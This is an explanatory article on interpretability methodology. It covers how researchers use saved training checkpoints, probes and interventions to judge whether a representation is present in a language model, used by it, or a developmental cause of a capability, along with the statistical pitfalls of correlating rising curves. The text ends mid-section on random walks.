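# Inferring Which Internal Computations Drive Capability from Training Trajectories

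## Checkpoints, probes and three meanings of "drives"

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, in many thousands of small steps. Researchers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They can later measure how well the network performed a task at each checkpoint and what its internal state contained. Many studies now use such measurements to infer which internal computations a capability depends on. The evidence is usually two curves that rise together over training, one for an internal representation and one for task performance.

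Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small language model to write programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid, in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. Each training example showed five pairs of starting and finished grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its finished one. The grids in between never appeared in the training text. About every 5% of training, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's internal state as it wrote programs. They trained small classifiers to use that state to predict where the robot was, which way it faced and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Over the second half of training, the classifiers grew more accurate while the share of correct programs rose to 92.4%. A straight line fitted to the two series gave an R² (the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for) of between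 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the classifier. They wrote that the representations emerge "in lockstep" with the ability to generate correct programs.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels and end up outperforming it. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both public language models. They trained a student from each checkpoint to judge which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful, and separately measured how well a simple classifier could make the same distinction from the checkpoint's internal state. The two accuracies rose together over the first 50 checkpoints, with an R² between 0.44 and 0.90 across the four combinations of model and dataset. Yao and colleagues concluded that the structure their classifier detects is the "necessary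 foundation" for the student's success.

It is easy to slip from describing timing ("in lockstep") to making a causal claim ("necessary foundation"). In everyday language, the causal claim is that the representation "drives" the skill. "Drives" can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own experiment.

### What researchers can read and change

Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The weights are fixed once training has stopped, while the activations change with every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm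 that transforms the activations step by step to produce an output.

In a transformer the layers communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream. A layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

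Here $h$ is the stream. The attention term moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the information at each token separately, using $h'_\ell$, the stream after the attention term has been added. Because each term is added, the stream at any layer is the original input plus all contributions so far, and a researcher can remove one contribution and see what changes. The attention term is a sum over several attention heads working in parallel. A circuit is a set of these parts and their connections that together carry out some computation. Circuits rarely account for all the variation in a behaviour, and Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60–80%.

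The probes in the two studies above are small classifiers. Researchers collect a network's activations on many inputs, label each input with the value of some variable (such as whether the robot faces east or west), and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe computes little more than a weighted sum of the activations. The variable's readability is the probe's accuracy on inputs held out from the probe's training. The network only supplies the activations. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that a probe measures the quality of a representation whether or not the network's output layers use it correctly.

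Three other tools change the activations while the network runs. For simplicity, suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and a probe has found the robot's direction in the first, which is positive for east and negative for west.

- Ablation removes or overwrites the information. Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 4), and the researcher checks whether the programs get worse.
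- Activation patching swaps in the value from another input. If the first number was −3 when the robot faced west, patching gives (−3, 4), and the question is whether the model now writes a program suited to a west-facing robot.
- Steering adds a chosen direction, scaled to taste. Adding 2 × (−1, 0) gives (1, 4), a push towards west.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the direction rarely lines up with any single one, but the operations are the same.

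### Presence, use and developmental cause

In its weakest sense, "drives" means that the information is present in the activations. The counterfactual here is about the input. If the robot had faced west instead of east, the activations at this checkpoint would have differed in a way that a probe could detect in new examples.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can succeed in two different situations. The variable may occupy one of the dominant directions of the activations, or the activations may contain such a wide and varied collection of features that almost any smooth quantity can be read off them. A linear probe can also miss a variable that the network does represent linearly, when many variables share the same space. Jin and Rinard had a related worry, that their model stored only the text of the inputs and the program while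 the probe itself worked out the robot's position. So they trained new probes on altered rules for what the commands mean. If the model had stored only the text, these probes should have done about as well as the original ones. They were less accurate, which is good evidence that the model's activations line up with the real rules. This suggests the information is present, but not whether the model uses it to write the next command.

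That further claim is use. Take one checkpoint and one set of inputs, and change nothing except the internal information. With $\theta_t$ for the weights at step $t$ and $S$ for the task score, use asserts that

$$S(\theta_t) - S(\theta_t \text{ with the information removed}) > 0$$

A variable can be present in a model's activations without the model using it to produce correct answers. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) followed eight tasks over training in models of several sizes. In every task, a linear probe could extract the correct output token at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. The paper cautions that the probe is a trained classifier and can itself learn part of the mapping from activations to answers. The result still shows that a variable can be readable at a checkpoint where the skill is missing.

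Developmental cause is the strongest claim and the one most people have in mind when they plot the two curves. It says that acquiring the representation during training brought the capability about. The counterfactual now concerns the history of the network. Rerun the training with the same data, the same random starting point and the same settings, but prevent the representation from forming, and the capability should arrive late, arrive weaker or never arrive. If $S_T$ is the score at the end of training,

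$$S_T(\text{ordinary run}) - S_T(\text{run in which the representation cannot form}) > 0$$

Intervening on a finished network cannot measure this difference, because the second term belongs to a network that nobody has trained yet. Barez and colleagues make this point about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern in the text. They argue that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but does not support the claim that the head's formation caused the capability to develop.

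In practice, a model can use a component that did not cause the capability to develop. Tigges and colleagues, whose work the same survey reviews, tracked circuits across checkpoints and found that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. Suppose attention head A does a job at step 10,000 and head B has replaced it by step 100,000. Ablating B in the final model severely damages performance on the task, so the model uses B. But the capability existed before B took over, so B's arrival cannot have produced it. The algorithm may still have caused the capability, whichever head ran it, so whether a causal claim is true can depend on whether it is about the head or the algorithm.

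The dependence can also fail in the other direction. A representation might serve as scaffolding, necessary for learning a skill but unused once the network has learned it. Ablating it in the final model would then have no effect on the skill, but that would not refute the claim that it was a developmental cause. So the three claims do not form a sequence in which each implies the ones before it. A representation must be present at a checkpoint to be used there, but it can have a role in learning a skill or in performing it now, and neither implies the other.

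### The causal diagram behind the two curves

We can draw this as a diagram with one node for the readability of the representation and another for the task score. The question is whether an arrow runs from readability to score. The diagram includes several other nodes either way.

The first is the training step, the number of updates so far. It determines how much data the network has seen. It also affects the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, which developers usually set on a schedule. Data seen and learning rate both affect the general reduction in loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. All three affect readability and the task score. More data gives the network more examples of nearly everything. A fall in the learning rate can let the weights settle, which may sharpen a representation and improve a score in the same few thousand steps. Many runs also switch to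 a different mixture of data partway through, which affects both measurements at once.

Readability and task score have a common cause by construction, because both are functions of the same weights, measured at the same moment. The open question is always whether they are related in any other way.

A small invented example shows how little the curves settle. Let overall progress run from 0 to 1 over five checkpoints.

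| Checkpoint | Overall progress | Readability | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |

The correlation between readability and score is exactly 1. At least four structures could have generated these columns:

- **The representation causes the skill.** The score equals twice the readability minus 90 points. Hold readability at 50% throughout training and the score never leaves 10%.
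- **The skill's training signal shapes the representation.** Each time the network gets a task example wrong, training adjusts the weights, and one result is a cleaner representation. Readability is then half the score plus 45 points. Holding readability down would cost the score nothing, while removing the task from the training data would flatten both curves.
- **A common cause moves both.** Readability is 50 points plus 40 times progress, the score is 10 points plus 80 times progress, and neither has any effect on the other. Hold readability at 50% and the score still reaches 90%.
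- **Chance.** The two quantities drift upwards for unrelated reasons. This is much likelier than it sounds, since series with trends produce large nonsense correlations as a matter of course.

No calculation from the readability and score columns can distinguish these explanations, because their predictions differ only for training runs that someone has altered. Real cases will often mix them. A representation may help the skill a little, but otherwise improve alongside it only because the whole model is improving.

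Both of the studies at the start have arrows of this kind that are easy to miss. Jin and Rinard probed their model while it wrote its own programs, so the model's behaviour directly affected measured readability by changing the material given to the probe. Early in training the model wrote highly repetitive programs, at one point the same nine commands whatever the task, and the probe's results were erratic because the programs varied so little. Jin and Rinard fitted their line only to the second half of training, after the worst of this had passed, which is sensible but leaves about ten snapshots of a single run.

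Yao and colleagues considered general progress as a rival explanation. They correlated the student's accuracy with the checkpoint's ordinary evaluation loss and found an R² of 0.26 to 0.45, against 0.44 to 0.90 for the probe, so they concluded that the probe was the better predictor. It was clearly better in three of the four combinations, but loss was very slightly better in the fourth, OLMo on the helpfulness data (0.448 against 0.440). More importantly, comparing the two correlations does not hold loss fixed. That would require testing whether, among checkpoints with the same loss, those with higher probe accuracy produce better students.

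There is another possible overlap. The main text of the study reports the student's accuracy through a linear head on a frozen network, and a linear head on frozen activations is very nearly a probe. Some of the agreement may then come from measuring one thing twice, once with true labels and once with the weak model's noisy ones. (An appendix describes the student's training as non-linear, so the overlap may be only partial.)

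Probe scores and task performance do not always rise together. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined a model during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns reward for answers that can be checked automatically. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. A probe for one type of arithmetic error scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and that spread is smaller than the margin of error. The same method could distinguish early from late checkpoints with a score of 0.93 when applied at the output token, so the flat scores were not simply due to an inability to detect change. The model may well use its representation of the error, but the gain did not come from that representation becoming easier to read.

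Results can also depend on the type of probe. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), the scores of linear probes rose from about 0.81 to 0.84 over training, while those of a more flexible type of probe fell slightly. The paper presents its checkpoint results as descriptions of a trajectory, without the usual significance tests, because each checkpoint depends on the one before, and this caution seems appropriate.

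### The case for watching training

Although the curves settle little, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, has argued for years against skipping the history and dissecting only the finished network. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, takes its title from a comparison with biology before Darwin, when people who saw only the finished animal told pleasing stories about what each trait was for. She argues that researchers who see only the finished network are prone to the same habit. A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, with a function early in training but none now. It may be a side effect of training that never had a function. Or it may have mattered only as a precondition for something else, as sensitivity to light had to come before a complex eye.

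Saphra's standard example is selective neurons, which respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, in networks that classify images. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she said that performance improved when researchers kept these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons visibly encode the class and seem to be just what the network needs to recognise it. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper Saphra co-authored, cites later work that explains the selectivity as a remnant of early training.

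In the interview, Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. Editing activations in a finished model can partly show how it works. But she worries that a neuron may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that switching it off ruins the model's French, even if the neuron has little to do with French in particular. Training history adds a constraint, because a structure responsible for some function should arise together with it. She gives the example of masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. They developed one kind of internal structure first, and immediately afterwards improved rapidly at difficult grammar.

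This is a good argument, but it works better for rejecting candidates than for confirming them. A structure that appears long after the skill cannot have caused it. If the structure appears just before the skill, it could be the cause, but so could many other things that developed in the same stretch of training. The grammar case is persuasive largely because the researchers then manipulated when the structure formed, and developmental claims require this kind of training-time experiment.

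Saphra's essay gives an example from her own work in which observing training was enough to answer the question. She and her colleagues trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the models fell into clusters, each with its own way of handling unfamiliar inputs. They suspected that training runs became trapped in separate regions, but one cluster might just have been an earlier stage of the other, with some runs progressing more slowly. The final models alone could not have ruled this out. Across several checkpoints, models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly tied to it as training went on, although some other models did cross over to the better cluster.

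She also notes that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that certain information is accessible within a model, which is a claim about presence. Others need more than history. "Causal claims require interventions!" she writes, and compares the study of antibiotic resistance, where biologists deliberately expose bacteria to the drug instead of waiting for exposure to happen naturally. She adds that even the claims researchers already make from observing training may need experimental confirmation.

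Biderman and colleagues sound a little more confident, holding that when an association persists throughout training and across different settings, "we can be confident in the link". Such repetition does make chance an unlikely explanation. It does less to rule out a common cause, since overall training progress is present in every run and setting, and it doesn't show the direction of causation. Their own examples support this, since the strongest include interventions as well as repeated observation.

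For some purposes, a correlation between a representation and a skill is enough. A representation that reliably becomes readable before a dangerous skill appears would be worth monitoring even if it caused nothing. Biderman and colleagues list prediction as the first of three abilities that a science of training should provide, followed by intervening in a run that is going wrong and designing training to produce chosen properties. They note that a curve fitted to earlier runs may forecast a property well without explaining its origin. But suppressing a representation to prevent a skill works only if the representation helps cause the skill.

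Researchers therefore do the work roughly in order of the resources each step requires. They first build the two series and check whether the series still agree after the shared trend is removed, whether the agreement recurs in repeated runs, whether the order of events fits, and whether the agreement holds up against rival candidates. They then intervene on saved checkpoints to test whether the model uses the computation for the capability. Finally, they change training itself, which takes the most resources, to test whether the computation is a developmental cause of the capability.

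## Building the two series from checkpoints

Both curves require checkpoints. Training a large language model just to watch it learn is expensive, so most studies use runs that other groups have published. A common choice is Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). Each run lasts 143,000 steps, with about 2 million tokens per step. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints from each run: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps.

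van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Each new run has its own random starting weights and its own arrangement of the data, so researchers can see whether a pattern recurs. The OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, often provide a second family. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses them as a check on Pythia because their architecture, data and training schedule are all different. It also lists suites that start too late or skip too much. TinyLlama's first checkpoint after the start is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3's are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens. In the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues saw most of their measures leave the starting level at around 2 billion tokens and settle near 20 billion. With SmolLM3's spacing, all of that would be over before the first trained checkpoint.

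Checkpoint spacing also affects the correlation. Suppose readability rises 10 points each time the step count doubles, from 60% at step 1,000 to 90% at step 8,000, and then stays there. The task score rises 10 points per doubling throughout, from 10% at step 1,000 to 80% at step 128,000. A researcher who samples at every doubling gets eight checkpoints and a correlation of 0.85. One who samples every 16,000 steps also gets eight checkpoints, but readability is 90% at all of them, so the correlation is undefined. Both spacings are valid, but they give weight to different parts of training. Pythia's schedule mixes doubling and even spacing, and 134 of its 154 checkpoints come from step 10,000 or later, so a correlation over all of them mostly describes late training.

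Even checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps can be too far apart to show a brief change. Early in training, Pythia-160M does worse than chance on a test of which of two people in a sentence receives something. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) could not resolve this dip with the public checkpoints, so they trained the model again, saving it every 50 steps through the relevant stretch, and found the lowest point at step 2,850. They released the checkpoints as *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*. The new run did not exactly reproduce the original, so its checkpoints don't fill the gaps in the original series. The two runs' losses on held-out text differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 on.

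Probing every checkpoint takes time, so researchers often probe far fewer than the suite offers. A suite with thousands of files can yield a scatter plot with only eight points. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used between seven and fourteen per model.

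### The corrupted Pythia-2.8B files

Before measuring anything, Xun computed a hash, a short string calculated from a file's bytes, for every weight file. Identical files always give the same hash and different files almost never do, so the hashes along one training run should all differ. But for Pythia-2.8B, some hashes matched because files labelled as different training steps contained exactly the same weights. Xun notes that checking the file size, or whether the file loads, would not have revealed this.

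William Li (2026) had traced the same fault in more detail in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, while looking into something else. EleutherAI trained two versions of each model, one on the standard Pile (a large collection of English text) and one on a deduplicated Pile (with repeated documents removed). Li found five generations of the 2.8B model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models.

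| Generation | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No visible problem | No visible problem |
| 3 | Every checkpoint copies the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost equal to the final deduplicated model | No visible problem |
| 5 | Depends on the file format | No visible problem |

In the fifth generation, each checkpoint of the standard model comes in several file formats. Two of them have the same fault as generation 4. A researcher who loads these gets a nearly finished model at "step 0" and every later step, and might conclude that the representation was there from the beginning. The third format splits the weights over several files, which contain the deduplicated model's weights from the same step. This error is more dangerous because the curves rise believably but belong to another model. Comparing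 hashes across steps of the run wouldn't reveal it, so the hashes must be compared with those of the deduplicated model.

Xun also cites a March 2026 report on EleutherAI's code repository that the files were identical from step 0 to step 6,300. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded the 2.8B model from their study because of duplicate weights. Li wrote that EleutherAI was fixing the files.

Li originally wanted to know whether the deduplicated 2.8B model had been trained on deduplicated data. He resumed training from its first checkpoint on each version of the Pile, and the standard Pile consistently produced weights closer to the published ones. In the same test on a 70-million-parameter model, the deduplicated Pile produced the closer weights, as it should. He calls this "convincing but not conclusive" evidence that EleutherAI used the wrong data for the 2.8B model, so even its intact files may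 be mislabeled.

Repeated runs can have hidden faults too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined three public 160-million-parameter runs that should differ from the original Pythia-160M in their starting weights. They did differ at step 0, but by step 1 some of those weights matched the original's exactly, as if something had reset them. Anyone who treats these runs as independent starts would overestimate the evidence they provide.

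### Refitting or freezing the probe

A probe trained at one checkpoint can fail at another even though the information is still there. In the earlier toy example, the activation has two numbers, and the first is positive when the robot faces east. If further training moves the robot's direction into the second number, the old probe does no better than guessing, while a newly trained one does as well as before. Measuring readability, as the term is used here, therefore requires refitting the probe at each checkpoint, which tests whether the information is available at all. A frozen probe tests only whether the information is still available in the same form.

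The choice between a frozen and a refitted probe can change the result a good deal. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of names and tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one person's task. They followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on code and probed for the correct task. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of refitted probes fell only to 0.792. Refitting removed about half of the apparent decline. They warn against treating the two halves as "moved" and "lost" information, because a linear probe can miss information that has changed in other ways.

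Frozen probes lose performance at very different rates. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the lost performance. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe from step 400,000 that predicted a model's success on benchmark questions still scored 0.74 (0.5 is guessing) at step 2,627,000. How much a probe loses also depends on the token's position in the input. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes from base models to versions with further training and found that they lost little performance on the tokens of the text itself, but more at the token where the model forms its answer.

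van der Wal and colleagues refitted their probes and measured the angle between the directions the probes used at successive checkpoints. The angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000 and then shrank to around 20 degrees, roughly following the learning rate. A frozen probe's curve is therefore likely to reflect the learning-rate schedule as well as the representation.

The choice of layer also affects the shape of the probe accuracy curve. In Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the gap in accuracy between the best layer and the last one widened to 0.317 over training. Researchers should choose the layer using separate data from the data behind the reported score, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their earlier plots for this reason.

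### Separating the probe's work from the network's

A probe with enough capacity can memorise labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test for this. Suppose the real task is to label each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "love" might always be class 7. Nothing in the network's training would teach it these labels, so a probe that predicts them has learned them itself. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In one comparison, a probe on a layer of the language model ELMo was about as accurate on parts of speech as a probe on a random representation, but much more selective.

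Selectivity can mislead when tracked over training, because control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a trained model and on one with random weights, and accuracy was substantially lower on the random one. Control accuracy may therefore rise during training simply because the network learns to tell words apart more clearly, and selectivity could stay flat even as accuracy on the real task improves. Plotting both accuracies is better than plotting only their difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks, because in real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task with one fixed label per word rewards pure memorisation.

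Shuffling labels is a more flexible version of the same idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would solve a problem. The success rate varied with the activations' position in the text, so a probe could have done well just by recognising the position. Shuffling the labels among activations from the same position kept each position's success rate but removed every other link between activations and success. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

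The other standard control is an untrained network. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed a small OLMo 2 model for the difference between sentences like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probe was right 58.6% of the time before the model had any training, against 50% for guessing. Probes on random networks can do surprisingly well when the input is informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) probed a language model for the location of places on a world map. With every layer above the trained word vectors randomised, the probe still accounted for about 38% of the variation in location.

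This baseline is essential for claims about presence, but it is one number per run, and subtracting the same number from every checkpoint leaves the correlation unchanged. A control task repeated at each checkpoint can change the correlation.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained a classifier using only which words occurred. Its accuracy was 86% on the moral sentences, 80% on a sentiment test, 63% on moral sentences that depend on combinations of mild words, and 59% on grammar. The probes crossed 70% accuracy in the same order, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 6,000. The order in which the model seems to acquire concepts may largely reflect how easy the test sets are.

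### Probes that reach their ceiling

Reblitz-Richardson's probe for the simple moral sentences had reached 94% by step 4,000 and was at 95% at step 36,000. The readability series is therefore flat apart from noise for nearly nine-tenths of the period, and any correlation with a task score over that stretch is a correlation with noise. Xun's probes scored at least 0.99 out of 1 at every model size from step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study, while the ability of Pythia-2.8B's own output to separate right from wrong answers rose from 0.53 to 0.97. A network can depend completely on a representation that stopped changing long ago, so the missing correlation is not evidence that the model doesn't use it.

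One remedy is to probe for a harder variable. Reblitz-Richardson's mild-word sentences contrast, for example, lying to protect a brother with lying to humiliate him. Probes trained on three types of these sentences and tested on a fourth improved from 55% to about 82%, but they too levelled off, around step 9,000. Another remedy is to use a finer measure than accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to break the probe. This threshold kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, falling from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of the change reflected the size of the activations. After rescaling, the threshold was nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0, so a new measure needs controls as much as accuracy does.

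Saphra and Lopez (2018) met the problem in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, for 50 passes through a set of Wikipedia articles. After each pass, they trained probes (then usually called diagnostic classifiers) for parts of speech, word meaning and topic. The probes' scores stayed nearly flat while the language model improved and its activations changed considerably. Saphra and Lopez concluded that such classifiers were "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics".

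Saphra and Lopez instead used SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). It takes two networks' activations on the same text, drops the minor directions of variation, and finds the pairs of directions, one from each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly. They compared the language model after each pass with a separate network trained only to predict a single property, such as parts of speech. For a ceiling, they compared two language models with different starting weights and got a score of about 0.64. For a floor, they used networks trained on shuffled labels. By this measure, the language model learned parts of speech early. Topic took longer to settle, and its score stayed consistently below its own floor.

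Their conclusion about probes now seems too broad. They took their first measurement after one full pass through the data, roughly 160,000 updates into training, by which time any early rise in probe scores was over. van der Wal and colleagues used checkpoints from step 0 and probes penalized for complexity, and found that scores rose steeply until step 10,000. SVCCA measures how similar two networks are, not whether a variable can be read from one of them.

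### Choosing the task score

The second series has a similar problem at the other end of its range, since accuracy can stay near zero while the model improves. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. The share of fully correct answers is then $p^{10}$.

| Checkpoint | Correct per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
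| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

The per-token score in the middle column rises in a straight line, while the whole-answer score in the last column seems to shoot up at the end. If readability equaled the per-token score, its correlation with that score would be 1, but its correlation with the whole-answer score would be only 0.86. Readability would also appear to rise first, because it would be halfway up at checkpoint 3, while whole-answer accuracy gets halfway only between checkpoints 4 and 5. That lag comes entirely from the scoring, so it could mislead any test that compares onsets.

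Researchers had reported that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scores and became smooth with partial credit. Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models stay at chance until their training loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous scores. So a jump may be real, but an accuracy curve alone cannot establish that.

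Continuous scores use the network's logits, the raw numbers it assigns to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. One option is the log-probability of the right answer. Another is the margin, the right answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked only at questions that Pythia-1.4B got wrong, where accuracy is zero by definition. The typical distance between the winning answer and the correct one shrank from 2.9 at step 1,000 to 1.6 at the end of training. (The questions it got wrong were not the same ones at both checkpoints, so this is only a rough comparison.)

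The log-probability of the correct answer can rise just because the model has learned the format. A model that learns the answer is always a city will give every city more probability, including the right one. This affects the margin less, and reporting the margin beside plain accuracy lets readers see which features of the curve depend on the measurement scale.

### Measurement error and shared items

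Test sets are often small. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 300 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends nearly 6 points either way. Neighbouring checkpoints rarely differ by that much.

*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports scores for a 7-billion-parameter model on 542 items during reinforcement learning. In one version of the training, the model passed 430 items at step 0 and 429 at step 30. The standard error of either score is about 1.7 points, or between nine and ten items. That overstates the uncertainty in the change, because the items were the same both times and an easy item is easy at both checkpoints. The uncertainty in the change depends on how many items switched between right and wrong.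 If ten went from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right, the net change of one item has a standard error of about $\sqrt{19}$, or 4.4 items, so it is still well within the noise. At step 90, the model passed 428 items in one evaluation and 426 in a repeat, a larger difference than the one between steps 0 and 30.

Independent noise in the two series pulls their correlation towards zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, set out the standard formula. Call a measurement's reliability $\rho$ the share of its variance that is real and not noise. Then, approximately,

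$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

If half of the variance in each series is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.4. Over a whole training run, the rise is usually so large that noise hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Using more test items is safer than correcting the correlation afterwards, which means dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (the share of each series' variance that isn't noise). Li and Ni tried this correction on two measures of how difficult images are to learn, and got impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, for 70 of 100 image classes, because the estimated reliabilities were sometimes close to zero.

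Noise that the two series share, by contrast, creates correlation between them. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two difficulty scores had a correlation of 0.28 when both came from the same training run, and they avoided this by taking the scores from different runs. A researcher comparing readability with task performance at a checkpoint has to take both from the same weights, but can measure them on different questions. Suppose the probe and the task are tested on the same 300 questions, and 12 of them depend on one fact that the model learns between two checkpoints. Both series can jump by 4 points at once, even though the general skill hasn't changed. Splitting the questions at random would not help much, because some of the 12 would land on each side. The split has to keep questions that share a fact or a template together.

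## Why unrelated curves correlate when both rise

Suppose a researcher has intact checkpoints, refits a probe at each one, uses separate test questions for the two series, and gets the results below. The numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Readability (probe accuracy) | Task score (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
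| 6 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages of the two series,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_t-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Readability averages 0.77 and the task score averages 0.43. They are 0.22 and 0.18 below their averages at checkpoint 1, and 0.15 and 0.20 above them at checkpoint 8, so the product of the two deviations is positive at both checkpoints. Adding the products for all eight checkpoints and dividing by the denominator of the correlation formula gives 0.1407/0.1460, or 0.96.

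The standard test of whether a correlation could be an accident uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of points. Here $t$ is 8.8. With eight points, anything beyond 2.45 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, which means that unrelated data should get that far only 5% of the time. They should reach 8.8 only about once in 8,000 tries.

Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, is exactly 1 for any two series that rise at every step, including these two. It replaces each value with its rank within its series and then applies Pearson's formula, and both series have the ranks 1 to 8 in order. Pearson's $r$ can't be negative for such series, because the later of any two checkpoints is higher in both. With eight checkpoints and no falls, the lowest possible $r$ is 1/7, or about 0.14, which occurs when one series rises only at the first step and the other only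 at the last.

Suppose the checkpoints are evenly spaced and the building uses electricity at a constant rate. The electricity meter reading then has a correlation of 0.98 with readability and 0.99 with the task score, both higher than the correlation between readability and the task score.

The test wrongly treats the eight checkpoints as independent observations, like the heights and weights of eight people. Checkpoint 5 is checkpoint 4 with more training, so it adds little new information.

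### Random walks

The British statistician Udny Yule described the problem in 1926 and called the results nonsense correlations. He wrote that quantities that vary with time can show high correlations "to which we cannot attach any physical significance whatever", even though they would pass the ordinary significance test (quoted in Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*).

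One of Yule's models was the random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step:

$$X_t = X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

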